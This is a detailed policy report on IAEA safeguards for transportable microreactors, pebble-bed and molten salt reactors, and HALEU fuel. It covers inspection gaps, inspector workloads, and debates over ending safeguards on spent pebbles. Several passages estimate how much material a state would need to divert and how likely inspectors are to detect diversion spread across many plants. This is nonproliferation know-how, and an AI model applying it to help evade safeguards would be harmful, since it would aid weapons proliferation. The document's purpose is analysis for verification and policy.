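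*Non-intrusive Monitoring of Sealed Microreactor Cores Using Physics-Informed Muon Scattering Tomography* (Ughade and Chatzidakis, 2026) simulates a microreactor based loosely on Westinghouse's eVinci design, with 61 hexagonal fuel blocks in a container 2.6 metres wide. Two pairs of 3-metre-square detector panels stood on opposite sides of the container. Three million muons were enough to reveal that one block was missing. Measuring each muon's momentum made the gap roughly twice as clear, because slow muons bend more than fast ones in the same material. More realistic detector errors reduced the clarity by only about 9 percent.

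A muon image could show inspectors where fuel was missing, which an antineutrino count cannot. But the simulation left the gap empty, and a state that removed fuel would probably fill it. A block containing depleted uranium would deflect muons almost exactly as the original fuel did.

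## Who verifies a reactor that is fuelled in one country and used in another?

Inspectors would have little need to image a sealed core if they had watched someone load it, but a transportable microreactor may be loaded in a country where the IAEA has no right to be present. *Concept of Operations for Microreactor Transportation* (Maheras and Adkins, 2020) defines microreactors as factory-built power reactors that produce up to about 20 megawatts of electricity. Developers hope to sell them to mines, islands and Arctic towns that now burn diesel. Maheras (2026) argues that a microreactor can be deployed quickly and cheaply only if it travels with its fuel inside, both to the site and, years later, back again.

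### From the factory to the site and back

Suppose a US company fuels a reactor in the United States and sends it to a state without nuclear weapons. The table traces the fuel between the two countries, based on the legal analysis in the IAEA's *Legal and Institutional Issues of Transportable Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) and the agency's model safeguards agreement.

| Stage | State responsible for the fuel | Who reports to the IAEA | Can inspectors check the fuel? |
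|---|---|---|---|
| Fuelling at the factory | United States | United States, if the IAEA has selected the plant | Only if the United States offers the plant and the IAEA selects it |
| Shipment | United States, then the host from an agreed point | Both, in advance | On arrival; earlier only with US consent |
| Operation | Host | Host | Yes |
| Move within the host state | Host | Host, for both sites | Yes |
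| Return | Host, then the United States from an agreed point | Host before shipment, United States after receipt | Before departure; later only if the United States offers the plant |

Ownership makes no difference to these duties. Even if the US company owned and ran the reactor throughout, the host state would still have to license it, declare its fuel and admit inspectors. *Applicability of the Milestones Approach to Deployments of Transportable Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), a paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, likewise says that a country new to nuclear power needs a competent regulator to meet its safeguards obligations, even if it buys a finished reactor.

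The host has to give advance notice of any import above one "effective kilogram". For enriched uranium, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so one effective kilogram is about 26 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent. Any practical microreactor core would exceed that. The two governments agree when safeguards responsibility passes from one to the other, which must be no later than the reactor's arrival. Countries that the reactor only passes through take on no safeguards responsibility.

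A move within the host state is legally simple, but the report of it could arrive well after the reactor has moved. Under the model agreement, routine reports of inventory changes are due within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, so a move on 1 March would not have to be reported until 30 April. The state would have to declare the new site's design earlier than that, but for a reactor meant to move often, the IAEA would probably want a specific notice period in the arrangements for the plant. A move to a third country would add another safeguards agreement and another handover.

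The host must notify the IAEA at least two weeks before it prepares the fuel for return to the supplier, which gives inspectors time to measure the reactor's radiation and apply seals. But most supplier states will not take back foreign spent fuel for permanent disposal, so the IAEA study advises the two governments to settle the return by treaty. Without a treaty, the reactor could remain in the host state for years after the end of its useful life, and inspectors would have to keep monitoring it.

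### A core that no inspector has seen

Verification is weakest at the factory. The other nuclear-weapon states have voluntary-offer agreements like China's, so the IAEA can select only from the plants they offer, and a state can withdraw a plant at any time. In 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions for only 10 selected facilities across all five nuclear-weapon states, according to a summary by the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency.

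Export rules do not give inspectors access to the seller's fuelling plant, because they apply mainly to the buyer. US law makes comprehensive IAEA safeguards in the recipient state a condition of nuclear cooperation (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, adopted a similar condition in 1992 and later made an exception for India. The United States must report the export of a reactor, and its additional protocol (a supplementary agreement that widens the IAEA's access) covers some component factories. But those provisions concern equipment and research, and give inspectors no general right to measure fuel as workers load it.

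How much notice the IAEA gets also depends on the supplier. In their voluntary-offer agreements, China and Russia promise advance reports only for exports from plants that the IAEA has selected, whereas France and the United Kingdom report exports from any plant they have offered. All five nuclear-weapon states have separately agreed to tell the agency about certain exports and imports.

When the reactor arrives, the host country becomes responsible for declaring material it may be unable to check. The model agreement relies on inspectors verifying imported material when it is unpacked, which does not happen with a sealed core. Burkart and Adams, both from the US State Department, point out in *Challenges and Notional Solutions for the Application of Agency Safeguards* that the seal shuts out the host's own authorities as well as the IAEA. They conclude that inspectors need to work both at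 the factory and at the reactor's site.

Design information raises a similar problem. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant or authorises one. For an imported reactor, the IAEA study reasonably takes this to mean the decision to import. But the drawings belong to a foreign company, and it is not settled who would then have to supply them, a question Mayhew raises in *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors*.

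The missing check is more likely to weaken later inspections than to let a supplier secretly ship a short-loaded core. A nuclear-weapon state has little reason to do that, since it could give its customer plutonium if it wanted to help with a bomb. But if a core came back after eight years with 10 kg too little uranium, inspectors could not tell whether the host had removed it or the factory had never put it in. The host could blame the factory, and an honest host could have trouble proving it had removed nothing.

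There is also a credible argument that these reactors make diversion harder. *Nonproliferation Aspects for Transportable Nuclear Plant Lifecycle*, a paper for an IAEA safeguards symposium, argues that a factory-sealed core that runs for ten years is more resistant to proliferation because the site never stores spent fuel. The host would not need refuelling machines either. These advantages do not remove the need to know what was in the core at the start.

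The IAEA's 2013 study found nothing distinctive about transportable plants for safeguards purposes. This is correct as regards the treaties that apply, but the study also advised nuclear-weapon states that export such plants to let the IAEA verify the design during construction, and it left the problem of fuel sealed in the supplier's country to negotiation. In 2015 the agency began a second study, specifically on exported, factory-fuelled reactors. *INPRO's activities in transportable nuclear power plants* (Bychkov and Sayin, 2024) reported that this second study was still going through publication nine years later.

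### What could close the gap?

The most direct remedy is for inspectors to watch the fuelling. In a nuclear-weapon state, the government would have to offer the factory for inspection, the IAEA would have to select it, and the company would have to show inspectors its proprietary design. Because the government can later withdraw the factory, a host that wants lasting assurance would also need its supply treaty to promise continued access. Whitlock and colleagues expect such access to require negotiation among several states. A buyer has some leverage because it can refuse a reactor that no inspector has verified.

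A supplier could instead put its fuelling plant in a state without nuclear weapons, where the IAEA would already have the right to verify the design during construction, check the fuel as it was loaded, and seal the reactor before export. Bychkov and Sayin list Canada, Denmark and South Korea, which have no nuclear weapons, among the countries exploring transportable or floating plants. This approach would require no new agreement with a nuclear-weapon state, but moving a factory to make inspection easier is a lot to ask of a company.

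Sealing a reactor before export preserves the results of a factory check. Whitlock and colleagues see a use for seals even on reactors whose fuel travels separately, because inspectors also want to know that nobody has altered the core's design in transit. The supplier and host would both have to accept the seals, and transport safety authorities would have to approve anything attached to the package. The parties should also agree beforehand what happens if a seal arrives broken. Otherwise the host could be left with a reactor it has paid for but cannot show to be intact.

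Tracking could show that a reactor had followed its declared route without a long unexplained stop. It would not prove that the fuel was still inside, so seals would be needed too. The supplier, host and carrier would have to agree to the tracking, and their security services might object to a device that broadcasts the position of a nuclear shipment. Encrypted or delayed reports would ease that worry but would be somewhat less timely.

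Transit states have no safeguards role, but they can stop or divert a shipment on safety grounds. Russia originally planned to fuel its floating power station, the *Akademik Lomonosov*, in St Petersburg. After Norway and other neighbours objected, Russia towed the station through the Baltic without fuel and loaded it in Murmansk. Khartabil notes in *IAEA Activities in Transportable Nuclear Power Plants* that no code covers the design of ships that carry reactors containing irradiated fuel. He adds that large reactor modules may not fit within the packaging rules that transport safety depends on.

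The parties could avoid much of this by shipping the reactor empty and sending the fuel separately. Inspectors could then check the fuel at the site, under the host country's safeguards agreement, before anyone closed the core. Existing rules cover this arrangement, but it would require a fuelling crew and equipment at every remote site, which developers of sealed reactors want to avoid.

### The U-Battery and the remote site

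The most specific safeguards assessment of a microreactor concerns the U-Battery, a helium-cooled design meant to generate 4 megawatts of electricity. In *International Safeguards for Microreactors*, Wootan, Schanfein and colleagues examined how its small quantity of fuel, long refuelling intervals and sealed storage would affect inspections, and whether design changes could help. They concluded that safeguarding widely deployed microreactors could take substantially more resources than safeguarding the same generating capacity at large plants. They also doubted that the IAEA's usual way of collecting and verifying design information would suit factory-built mobile reactors. Urenco, the enrichment company that led the U-Battery project, ended it in 2023, but the same questions apply to competing designs.

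By a rough calculation, a U-Battery producing about 10 megawatts of heat would need about 300 kg of uranium to run for five years at full power, assuming an average burnup of 60 gigawatt-days per tonne. At 19.75 percent enrichment, that contains 60 kg of uranium-235, or 0.8 of a significant quantity. A large power station has hundreds of significant quantities on one site, but inspectors have to make a separate journey to each small reactor.

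Remote sites make the journeys longer and, as Swan warned, weaken the deterrent effect of unannounced visits. If the only way in is a weekly flight to a gravel airstrip, the operator will have days of warning. The state controls visas and domestic flights, and bad weather is an excuse for delay that nobody can disprove. Swan also lists the cost of such visits relative to their benefit as a separate concern.

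A few days' warning of an inspection would not help a state much if it had to open a sealed core. Cutting into a vessel full of irradiated fuel takes shielding, heavy equipment and time, and it should leave marks. Warning is more useful to someone who has tampered with a camera or data link and wants to restore it before the inspectors arrive. The loss of surprise therefore makes it more important that monitoring equipment reports promptly and resists tampering.

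Some designs would run with nobody on site. In *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"*, a study for the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Findlay (2025) asks how inspectors would work at such a plant, since they normally rely on staff to let them in, escort them and explain the records. He also mentions reactors on trucks and barges for disaster zones, where a government might reasonably want power before the paperwork is done.

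### Inspector-days per significant quantity

Bowen (2019), in *International Safeguards, Security, and Regulatory Aspects*, thought that even small light-water reactors, whose fuel is familiar, might take more safeguards effort per megawatt than large ones. The difference could be large for microreactors, since it would take 200 of them, each producing 5 megawatts of electricity, to match one reactor producing 1,000 megawatts.

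We assume the large reactor takes 20 inspector-days a year, including travel. IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and Findlay counts 724 safeguarded facilities that year. The average is 19 days per facility, if the total includes travel and inspectors spent little of that time at the many smaller locations. The reactor's core contains 95 tonnes of uranium at an average enrichment of 2.5 percent, and 500 kg of plutonium. Its storage pool holds 1,000 spent assemblies with 475 tonnes of uranium at 0.8 percent, and 4,500 kg of plutonium.

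This estimate assumes that two inspectors visit each microreactor once a year and are away for five days, mostly travelling. The reactor produces 15 megawatts of heat and runs for eight years without refuelling, like Westinghouse's eVinci. With continuous operation and the same burnup and enrichment as in the U-Battery calculation, it starts with about 730 kg of uranium, containing 144 kg of uranium-235, or nearly two significant quantities. If plutonium builds up to about 1 percent of the original uranium, it roughly offsets the uranium-235 that burns away, so the total stays near two significant quantities. Spent cores go back to the supplier and are not counted.

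| | One large reactor | 200 microreactors |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector-days a year | 20 | 2,000 |
| Significant quantities in the cores | 94 | 400 |
| Significant quantities including the pool | 707 | 400 |
| Inspector-days per significant quantity, cores only | 0.2 | 5 |
| Inspector-days per significant quantity, including the pool | 0.03 | 5 |

The fleet takes 100 times as many inspector-days for the same electricity. Per significant quantity, it takes about 24 times as many if only the cores are counted, and about 175 times as many if the pool is included. The exact ratios depend on the assumptions, but the main cause is that inspectors have to make a separate trip to each of the 200 sites.

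The IAEA could cut the work by visiting a random fifth of the sites each year and relying on remote monitoring for the rest. Inspecting the fleet would then take 400 inspector-days, or one per significant quantity. But a given reactor would have a 17 percent chance (0.8⁸) of completing its eight-year cycle without a visit. Random visits would therefore only supplement the seals and cameras.

A fleet of 200 reactors with eight-year cores needs 25 new cores a year. If two inspectors spent three days at the factory for each loading, including travel, the work would take 150 inspector-days a year, less than a tenth of the effort of the annual visits. It would also give inspectors a verified starting point for every later visit to a remote site.

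### Who would pay for the inspectors?

The IAEA's regular safeguards budget is €167.7 million a year, according to Findlay. That is about €12,000 for each of 14,000 field days, so 2,000 more days would cost €24 million, or 14 percent of the budget. The actual increase might be smaller, because the average includes laboratories, computers and headquarters staff that the agency would need anyway.

Even so, the money would be hard to find. Member states have held the IAEA's budget to zero real growth for years. Between 2019 and 2023, the safeguards budget rose by 12.5 percent while prices in the euro area rose by 17.6 percent, so its purchasing power fell by about 4 percent. Meanwhile, the number of inspections grew from 1,962 in 2012 to 2,324 in 2023. In 2024, the IAEA reported more than 3,000 field activities of all kinds at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. By 30 June 2025, 191 states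 had safeguards agreements in force.

Findlay thinks the agency has time to prepare for new reactors. He expects about 20 large ones to come under safeguards in states without nuclear weapons by the early 2030s, and perhaps seven more in India. At 20 inspector-days a year each, those 27 reactors would need 540 inspector-days, about a quarter of what the microreactor fleet would need. He leaves microreactors out of his projections, so his conclusion does not cover a rapid spread of them.

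Inspections at a factory in a nuclear-weapon state are hard to fund. Findlay reports that the regular budget contains no money for verification under voluntary-offer agreements, and he doubts that such work is money well spent. His doubt is fair for a domestic power station in a country that already has nuclear weapons, but less persuasive for a factory whose reactors are going to states without them. The 150 inspector-days would cost €1.8 million a year at the average rate. Findlay suggests that states planning new reactors pay into a fund in advance, and buyers of sealed cores could reasonably contribute to the factory checks.

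### Which microreactors are coming?

No fuelled microreactor appears to have crossed a border yet. The IAEA was still working on national and international deployment models in 2026, and the WNTI, a nuclear transport industry body, posted a notice of a technical meeting on the subject scheduled for that April. The designs below are among those Maheras listed in February 2026.

| Design | Company | Electrical output (megawatts) | Years between refuellings |
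|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleidos | Radiant | 1.2 | 4–6 |
| eVinci | Westinghouse | 5 | 8 |
| XENITH | X-energy | 5 | 3 or more |
| NuSun | NuCube | 1 | 10 or more |
| Kronos | Nano Nuclear | 3.5–15 | 20 |

All five use TRISO fuel. In July 2025, the US Department of Energy chose Kaleidos and a test version of eVinci for the first experiments in a converted containment building at Idaho National Laboratory. These are civilian projects, so the United States could offer them to the IAEA for inspection, but it doesn't have to, and the IAEA doesn't have to inspect them if it does. Westinghouse has at least considered inspections early. Mayhew reports that in 2023 the company judged that designing eVinci with safeguards in mind was, on balance, good for business.

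Project Pele is a TRISO-fuelled reactor for the US military. *Risk-Informed Approach for Regulatory Approval of Microreactor Transport* (Coles, 2022) describes work by Coles's laboratory for the US Defense Department on the risks of moving the reactor. Its builder, BWXT, began making the core in 2025. The US Army's Janus programme, which started in October 2025, aims to put commercially built microreactors on army bases. The US voluntary-offer agreement excludes activities of direct national security significance, so the IAEA has no right to inspect the reactors in either programme.

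Russia's *Akademik Lomonosov*, which has supplied power to the Arctic town of Pevek since 2019, is larger than a microreactor, but it has already travelled by sea with fuel on board. It went from one Russian port to another, so the fuel never came under a second country's safeguards agreement. Findlay lists the station as outside IAEA safeguards.

A military reactor at an overseas base would be a harder case. If the United States sent one to a base in an allied state without nuclear weapons, the fuel would be on the ally's territory but under American control. The ally's comprehensive safeguards agreement covers peaceful nuclear activities, and the two governments could argue that supplying power to a foreign army is not a peaceful activity. The IAEA might then have no right to inspect the reactor at any stage of its life.

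## Does spreading material thinly make exact accounting unnecessary?

The IAEA could spare more inspectors for remote reactors if some fuel needed less exact accounting. Boyer and colleagues argue that a state would have to remove more than 50,000 spent PBMR pebbles to obtain 8 kg of plutonium, and that effective, reliable seals and cameras should easily detect a removal that large. If they are right, inspectors could concentrate on the exits and worry less about how much plutonium each pebble contains.

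### The case for ending safeguards on spent pebbles

Some nuclear engineers go further and argue that the IAEA could stop applying weapons safeguards to spent pebbles. Their case depends on burnup. The PBMR's designers aimed for about 90 gigawatt-days per tonne. X-energy and Kairos Power plan for more than 150, and Kairos Power's commercial reactor should come close to 200. Long irradiation consumes most of the plutonium-239, the isotope weapon makers want, and leaves a larger share of other isotopes. At these burnups, plutonium-239 makes up 44 percent of the plutonium, compared with about 94 percent in weapons-grade material.

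Another 4 percent is plutonium-238, which gives off about 540 watts per kilogram. A kilogram of the mixture therefore produces about 22 watts (0.04 × 540), and a significant quantity produces about 173 watts. Anyone building a weapon would have to shape, assemble and store the metal while it gives off this heat.

The leftover uranium is unattractive too. It contains 62 percent as much uranium-236 as uranium-235, and centrifuges separate the two poorly because their masses differ by only one unit. Natural uranium is easier to enrich because its main isotope, uranium-238, is three units heavier than uranium-235. A state that wanted plutonium would have to process more than 51,000 Kairos pebbles and break through the hard shells of the TRISO particles in each one. The engineers conclude that a state could make a weapon more easily from natural uranium.

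Under the IAEA's model agreement, safeguards end when material has been consumed, has become practicably irrecoverable, or is too dilute to use in any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards. The IAEA's highest provisional limit for ending safeguards on waste from reprocessing plants is 2,500 g of plutonium per cubic metre. Kairos pebbles contain about 4,460 g per cubic metre of pebble, but a bin of pebbles is partly empty space. If the pebbles fill half the bin, the average across the bin is 2,230 g per cubic metre, just under the limit.

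If safeguards ended, the state would no longer have to account to the IAEA for the plutonium in these pebbles, and inspectors would not have to estimate it. A repository that held only this fuel would need no safeguards. The engineers' proposal would still include counting pebbles as they go into storage, scanning the canisters for unusual radiation readings, and guarding the fuel against theft for a dirty bomb. As a milder option, they suggest a separate category with lighter requirements.

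One proposal would keep safeguards on fresh and partly burnt fuel but give priority to detecting target pebbles of depleted uranium or thorium. A pebble-bed reactor runs with little spare capacity to absorb neutrons, so a large number of these pebbles would force the operator to load more fresh fuel. Inspectors could look for this by comparing the reactor's power with its fuel consumption.

### How strong is the case?

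Doubling the burnup has hardly changed the number of pebbles needed for a significant quantity, and the new pebbles are smaller. A Kairos pebble is 4 cm across and light enough to float in molten salt, so 51,000 of them would weigh roughly 3 tonnes, compared with about 10 tonnes for the PBMR equivalent. At the loose packing assumed above, they would fill about 3.4 cubic metres, less than the interior volume of a large spent-fuel cask. Removing them would not be an enormous operation, though a working camera should still catch it.

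The case for ending safeguards therefore rests on the poor quality of the plutonium, which IAEA rules largely ignore. The 8 kg figure applies to all plutonium containing less than 80 percent plutonium-238. This policy has some technical support. *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Department of Energy's conclusion that even a state or group using first-generation designs could make a weapon from reactor-grade plutonium. The plutonium in high-burnup pebbles is worse for weapons than most reactor-grade material, so that conclusion may not fully apply. But the engineers themselves call for a study of whether a state could credibly use it, and it would be odd to end safeguards before knowing the answer.

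The waste limit gives them limited help, because a densely packed bin would exceed it. A bin would go over the limit at any packing above 56 percent, and random packing can reach 64 percent, at which the bin would contain about 2,850 g of plutonium per cubic metre. The engineers suggest counting only the isotopes that slow neutrons readily split, which would bring the figure back under the limit, but the IAEA's accounts cover all the plutonium.

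The plutonium would also be hard to call irrecoverable. In the 1980s, a US government plant in Idaho recovered enriched uranium from graphite fuel made for nuclear rocket tests. That fuel lacked TRISO's silicon carbide shells, so it is only a partial precedent, but it shows that graphite alone will not stop a state with an industrial plant from recovering the material.

Partly burnt pebbles create a more practical problem because they look like spent ones. In the PBMR model by Kovacic and colleagues, a pebble acquires two-thirds of its final plutonium-239 on its first pass through the core, before most of the unwanted isotopes have formed. Inspectors could exempt a pebble only if they knew it had reached high burnup, so they would still depend on the burnup monitor. A state could also send partly burnt pebbles to the exempt store and collect them later. The engineers expect a radiation scan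 to reveal this, since properly spent pebbles all have similar burnup. A scan should find a thick layer of partly burnt pebbles, but it could easily miss the same number mixed evenly through the bin.

Whether natural uranium is an easier route to a weapon depends on what a state already has. It may not be easier for a state that has a reprocessing plant but no centrifuges. If a route is difficult, inspectors have reason to spend less effort on it, which supports the engineers' lighter category more than it supports ending safeguards.

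### Is fuel salt too hot and dilute to steal?

Higgins and colleagues make a similar argument about theft from molten salt reactors. The plutonium is so dilute that a thief would have to process a much larger mass of material to get 8 kg, and the intense radiation limits the ways of removing any salt. The team suggests a "credit system" that would take this self-protection into account when setting a plant's safeguards.

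Although the plutonium is dilute, a diverter would need to take only a small volume of salt. Uranium makes up about 62 percent of the salt's weight in the Sandia model, so the MSDR, with 121 tonnes of heavy metal, contains about 195 tonnes of salt. Near the end of the salt's life, a diverter would need 0.67 percent of the salt, or 1.3 tonnes, to get 8 kg of plutonium. If the salt is three to four times as dense as water, this is less than half a cubic metre.

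Two pressurised-water assemblies weigh about the same as that quantity of salt and contain about as much plutonium, because plutonium makes up roughly 1 percent of the heavy metal in both fuels. The salt is therefore no more dilute than ordinary spent fuel, which the IAEA fully safeguards. It is also easier to remove gradually, because a liquid can be drawn off a litre at a time and a solid assembly cannot.

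Radiation is also much less of an obstacle to a state than to a thief, as Hogue and colleagues acknowledged. *EOs & Nuclear Weapons-Usable Plutonium as Civilian Fuel* (Kuperman, von Hippel and colleagues, 2025), a letter from 17 specialists to US congressional committees, cites a 2009 assessment by six US national laboratories of processing methods that leave plutonium mixed with other radioactive material. The laboratories found that these methods offered "minimal additional proliferation resistance" if a state diverted material, misused a plant or openly broke its commitments. They were assessing reprocessing, not reactor salt, but the same reasoning applies to a state that can handle highly radioactive material remotely.

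Self-protection also fades with time. Most of the penetrating radiation from old spent fuel comes from caesium-137, which decays far faster than plutonium-239, whose half-life is about 24,000 years. A credit that was reasonable when the salt left the reactor could be far too large a century later, so the regulator would have to review it.

### Small amounts at many sites

Dilution arguments usually consider one plant at a time, but a state could collect small amounts from many. US policy once took this into account. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), describes the advice Lawrence Hafstad of the US Atomic Energy Commission gave in 1954 on exporting research reactor fuel. He recommended treating uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent as having no weapons significance only if a country's total holding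 stayed below a limit. That limit depended on enrichment, falling from 100 kg of uranium at 10 percent to 31 kg at 20 percent. Early exports complied with it, but the United States later abandoned it.

Kemp and colleagues report that regulators writing national security rules, by contrast, considered simultaneous thefts from several research reactors implausible. The rules could therefore treat each reactor as a minor risk, because one alone held too little of this uranium to make a weapon practical. Ruling out simultaneous thefts is reasonable for independent thieves, but a state can take material from every reactor it controls.

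Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state can ask the agency to exempt up to 1 kg of plutonium from safeguards. This limit applies to the whole country, so small quantities at different sites count toward the same total. About 6,400 spent Kairos pebbles would contain that much plutonium.

Inspectors can add up losses as well. Suppose a state takes 0.8 kg of plutonium from each of ten plants, or 8 kg in total, and sigma MUF is 1 kg at each plant. The table gives the chance of detecting the loss with different tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

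| Test | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| One plant tested alone | 20% |
| Ten plants tested separately, 5% false alarms overall | 32% |
| Total for all ten plants, independent errors | 81% |
| Total for all ten plants, identical errors | 20% |

If the errors are independent, sigma for the total is √10 × 1 kg, or about 3.2 kg. But ten reactors of the same design would probably rely on the same computer code and share its errors. In the worst case, sigma for the total is 10 kg and the advantage disappears. Laboratory analysis of fuel from a few of the plants could reduce this shared error.

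The plants would also have to close their balances at about the same time, or the state could move fuel between them to cover a shortage. A national regulator that judges each licensee separately might not see a pattern across plants. The IAEA is better placed to see it because it draws conclusions about the whole state.

### The dispute over fresh HALEU

Radiation does not protect fresh HALEU, and a state would not have to separate plutonium from it. TRISO pebbles still spread it so thinly that obtaining a significant quantity, 75 kg of uranium-235, would take about 69,100 fresh Xe-100 pebbles or 63,900 Kairos pebbles. But the factory that makes the pebbles handles the uranium before diluting it with graphite, and many other reactors will use more concentrated fuel.

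The 75 kg figure assumes that a state would have to enrich the uranium further. Uranium at 20 percent enrichment counts as directly usable in a weapon, so 125 kg of it is a significant quantity. At 19.75 percent, a significant quantity is 380 kg, although the two materials are physically almost the same. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, who traces this distinction to the IAEA's first safeguards glossary, in 1980.

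Kemp and colleagues, who include Lyman, argued in *Science* that the practical enrichment limit for weapons is about 12 percent rather than 20 percent. Research reactors used little HALEU, but the US government was funding more than ten power reactor designs whose cores would hold several hundred to many thousands of kilograms. A single core might therefore hold enough for a weapon. They called for a new study by the weapons laboratories, checked by independent experts.

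They also proposed keeping power reactor fuel below 10 to 12 percent enrichment and, if developers went higher, giving security-relevant quantities of HALEU the strictest physical protection, Category I, which aims to prevent theft. Current rules put HALEU no higher than Category II, which aims to detect theft early.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied in an open letter that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years without evidence of attempted diversion. It said that making a weapon from advanced reactor fuel would be very difficult, and impossible with some types. It also objected to the United States changing an international threshold on its own. The record is reassuring about research reactors but provides little evidence about power reactors with tonnes of HALEU. Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel made this point in a later exchange, as reported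 in Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*. They added that each country is responsible for its own nuclear security.

Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, questioned the technical estimate and argued that the proposed limit would cost much more than Kemp and colleagues had suggested. They found that Kemp and colleagues' prediction of "only modest economic consequences" for many designs was supported only by a workshop report on microreactors. Larger TRISO reactors could probably manage with less than 10 percent enrichment, but the smallest could not. Fast reactors fuelled with uranium need more than 12 percent, so a lower limit could push their developers towards plutonium, which might make proliferation easier.

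That criticism weakens the case for an enrichment limit more than the case for better protection. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) proposes protecting HALEU much like Category I material once it contains about 20 kg of uranium-235. Developers could keep their fuel but would pay more to guard it. The threshold corresponds to about 100 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, or about 17,000 fresh Kairos pebbles. By the earlier rough estimate, a new core for an eVinci-sized microreactor would contain seven times the threshold.

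Production is already well beyond that scale. The World Nuclear Association's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)* reports that the US company Centrus Energy had produced more than 1,900 kg of HALEU, as uranium hexafluoride, by June 2026. If that weight includes the fluorine and the enrichment is 19.75 percent, the material contains about 250 kg of uranium-235. That is more than twelve times Lyman's threshold but only 3.4 of the IAEA's significant quantities.

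Both critics and supporters of Kemp and colleagues accepted that the risks deserved a review. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the US weapons laboratories, was best placed to arrange one. Hruby (2025), then head of the NNSA, said in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* that the agency was finalising plans to commission a National Academies report. IPFM expected the study to go ahead despite the change of administration that month. No public report appears to have followed, though Hruby had said such reports are largely classified.

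Kemp and colleagues wanted an outside check because the Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA, was also promoting HALEU. That concern still applies, as NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (July 2026) described how the agency's nonproliferation office was diluting surplus high-enriched uranium to make HALEU for industry.

The NRC has proposed new security rules in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, the Union of Concerned Scientists criticises much of the proposal but welcomes its stronger protection of HALEU against theft. An NRC schedule set publication of the final rule for 23 November 2026. Stricter US security would make HALEU harder to steal, but it would not change the IAEA's 75 kg figure.

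## Which rules apply to a reactor that fits neither category?

The 75 kg figure for HALEU is the same in every plant, but what an operator must declare and how inspectors check it depend on the kind of plant. The IAEA and the NRC both wrote their rules with two kinds of plant in mind. Reactors keep their fuel in large numbered units, while fuel factories handle it as powder, liquid or small pieces. A pebble-bed or liquid-fuel plant is legally a reactor, but its fuel accounting is more like a factory's.

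A reactor that fits neither category is still subject to inspection. Whitlock and colleagues report the IAEA's position that a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must accept safeguards on every reactor, whatever its size or technology. How to apply them to a reactor outside both categories is still an open question.

### The IAEA's three types of reactor

The IAEA's Safeguards Criteria set out what inspectors should verify at each type of facility, how often and how thoroughly. Boyer and colleagues considered three headings for a pebble-bed reactor and rejected all of them. Two of them, light-water reactors and reactors that refuel while running, such as the CANDU, are for fuel in whole assemblies or bundles. Boyer and colleagues took the third, "Other", to mean gas-cooled reactors with prismatic fuel, which consists of graphite blocks large enough to count. A pebble-bed reactor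 refuels while running, like a CANDU, but its fuel is in bulk form, so they proposed a separate class of "bulk-fuel reactor".

Liquid-fuelled reactors are even further from the existing types. In *Gap Analysis of Advanced Reactor Construction and Safeguards Implementation*, Ball, Harrison and colleagues (2021) conclude that inspectors cannot treat a liquid-fuelled reactor like a light-water one, and that some of the accounting techniques and instruments it needs may not exist yet. They also point out that a sealed vessel, even one with conventional fuel, conflicts with the IAEA's practice of inventorying the core every year.

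The criteria no longer determine the inspection effort by themselves. The agency's document on state-level safeguards, IAEA (2014), puts more weight on the state as a whole. Planners identify the routes a state could use to obtain material for a weapon, set technical objectives for each route, and then decide how much verification each plant needs. Two identical pebble-bed reactors could therefore receive different treatment, because spent pebbles would matter more in a state with a reprocessing plant than in one with no means of extracting the plutonium.

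This makes the missing category less of a formal obstacle, because planners do not have to assign the reactor to a type that does not suit it. But they also have no standard set of measures to start from. Analysing a state's routes to a weapon may show that inspectors need to know how much plutonium is in a storage bin, but the inspectors still need an instrument that can measure it.

### Has the IAEA adopted an approach for any of these reactors?

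The IAEA settles the details plant by plant. Ball and colleagues describe the traditional sequence, in which a state chooses a site and a design, notifies the agency, and then negotiates a plan for that facility with it. Whitlock and colleagues say that the resulting approaches are confidential. The IAEA publishes good-practice guidance for reactor designers, but there is no engineering standard that a company can design to.

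The IAEA has probably had working approaches for a few pebble-bed reactors. It selected China's HTR-PM for safeguards in 2017, and West Germany's two pebble-bed reactors operated under a comprehensive agreement in the 1980s. No detailed account of the HTR-PM approach appears to be public. The closest is Miao's proposal, written before the reactor started. Molten salt reactors have run only in the United States and China, so the IAEA has never been obliged to safeguard one. It has not announced an approach for any liquid-fuel reactor.

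In 2018, the IAEA began a task to prepare for small reactors before any state declared one. The task works through member states' support programmes, which contribute expertise and money beyond the regular budget. For each design, the company and the agency write an internal Safeguards Technical Report containing the information needed to plan inspections. IAEA staff can start from this report when a state declares that it will build the reactor. Preparing early matters because small reactors should be much quicker to build than large ones, which have often taken a decade or more and so gave the agency time to develop an approach.

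By October 2024, nine support programmes had joined, including those of the United States, Russia and China. They were discussing designs that included pebble-bed and molten salt reactors. Some reports were almost finished, while other discussions had barely started. Whitlock and colleagues acknowledge that progress was slower than expected, mainly because participation is voluntary and companies had other priorities. Some companies worried about confidentiality or about paying for safeguards research before they had a customer. The US programme also could not nominate particular companies without seeming to favour them.

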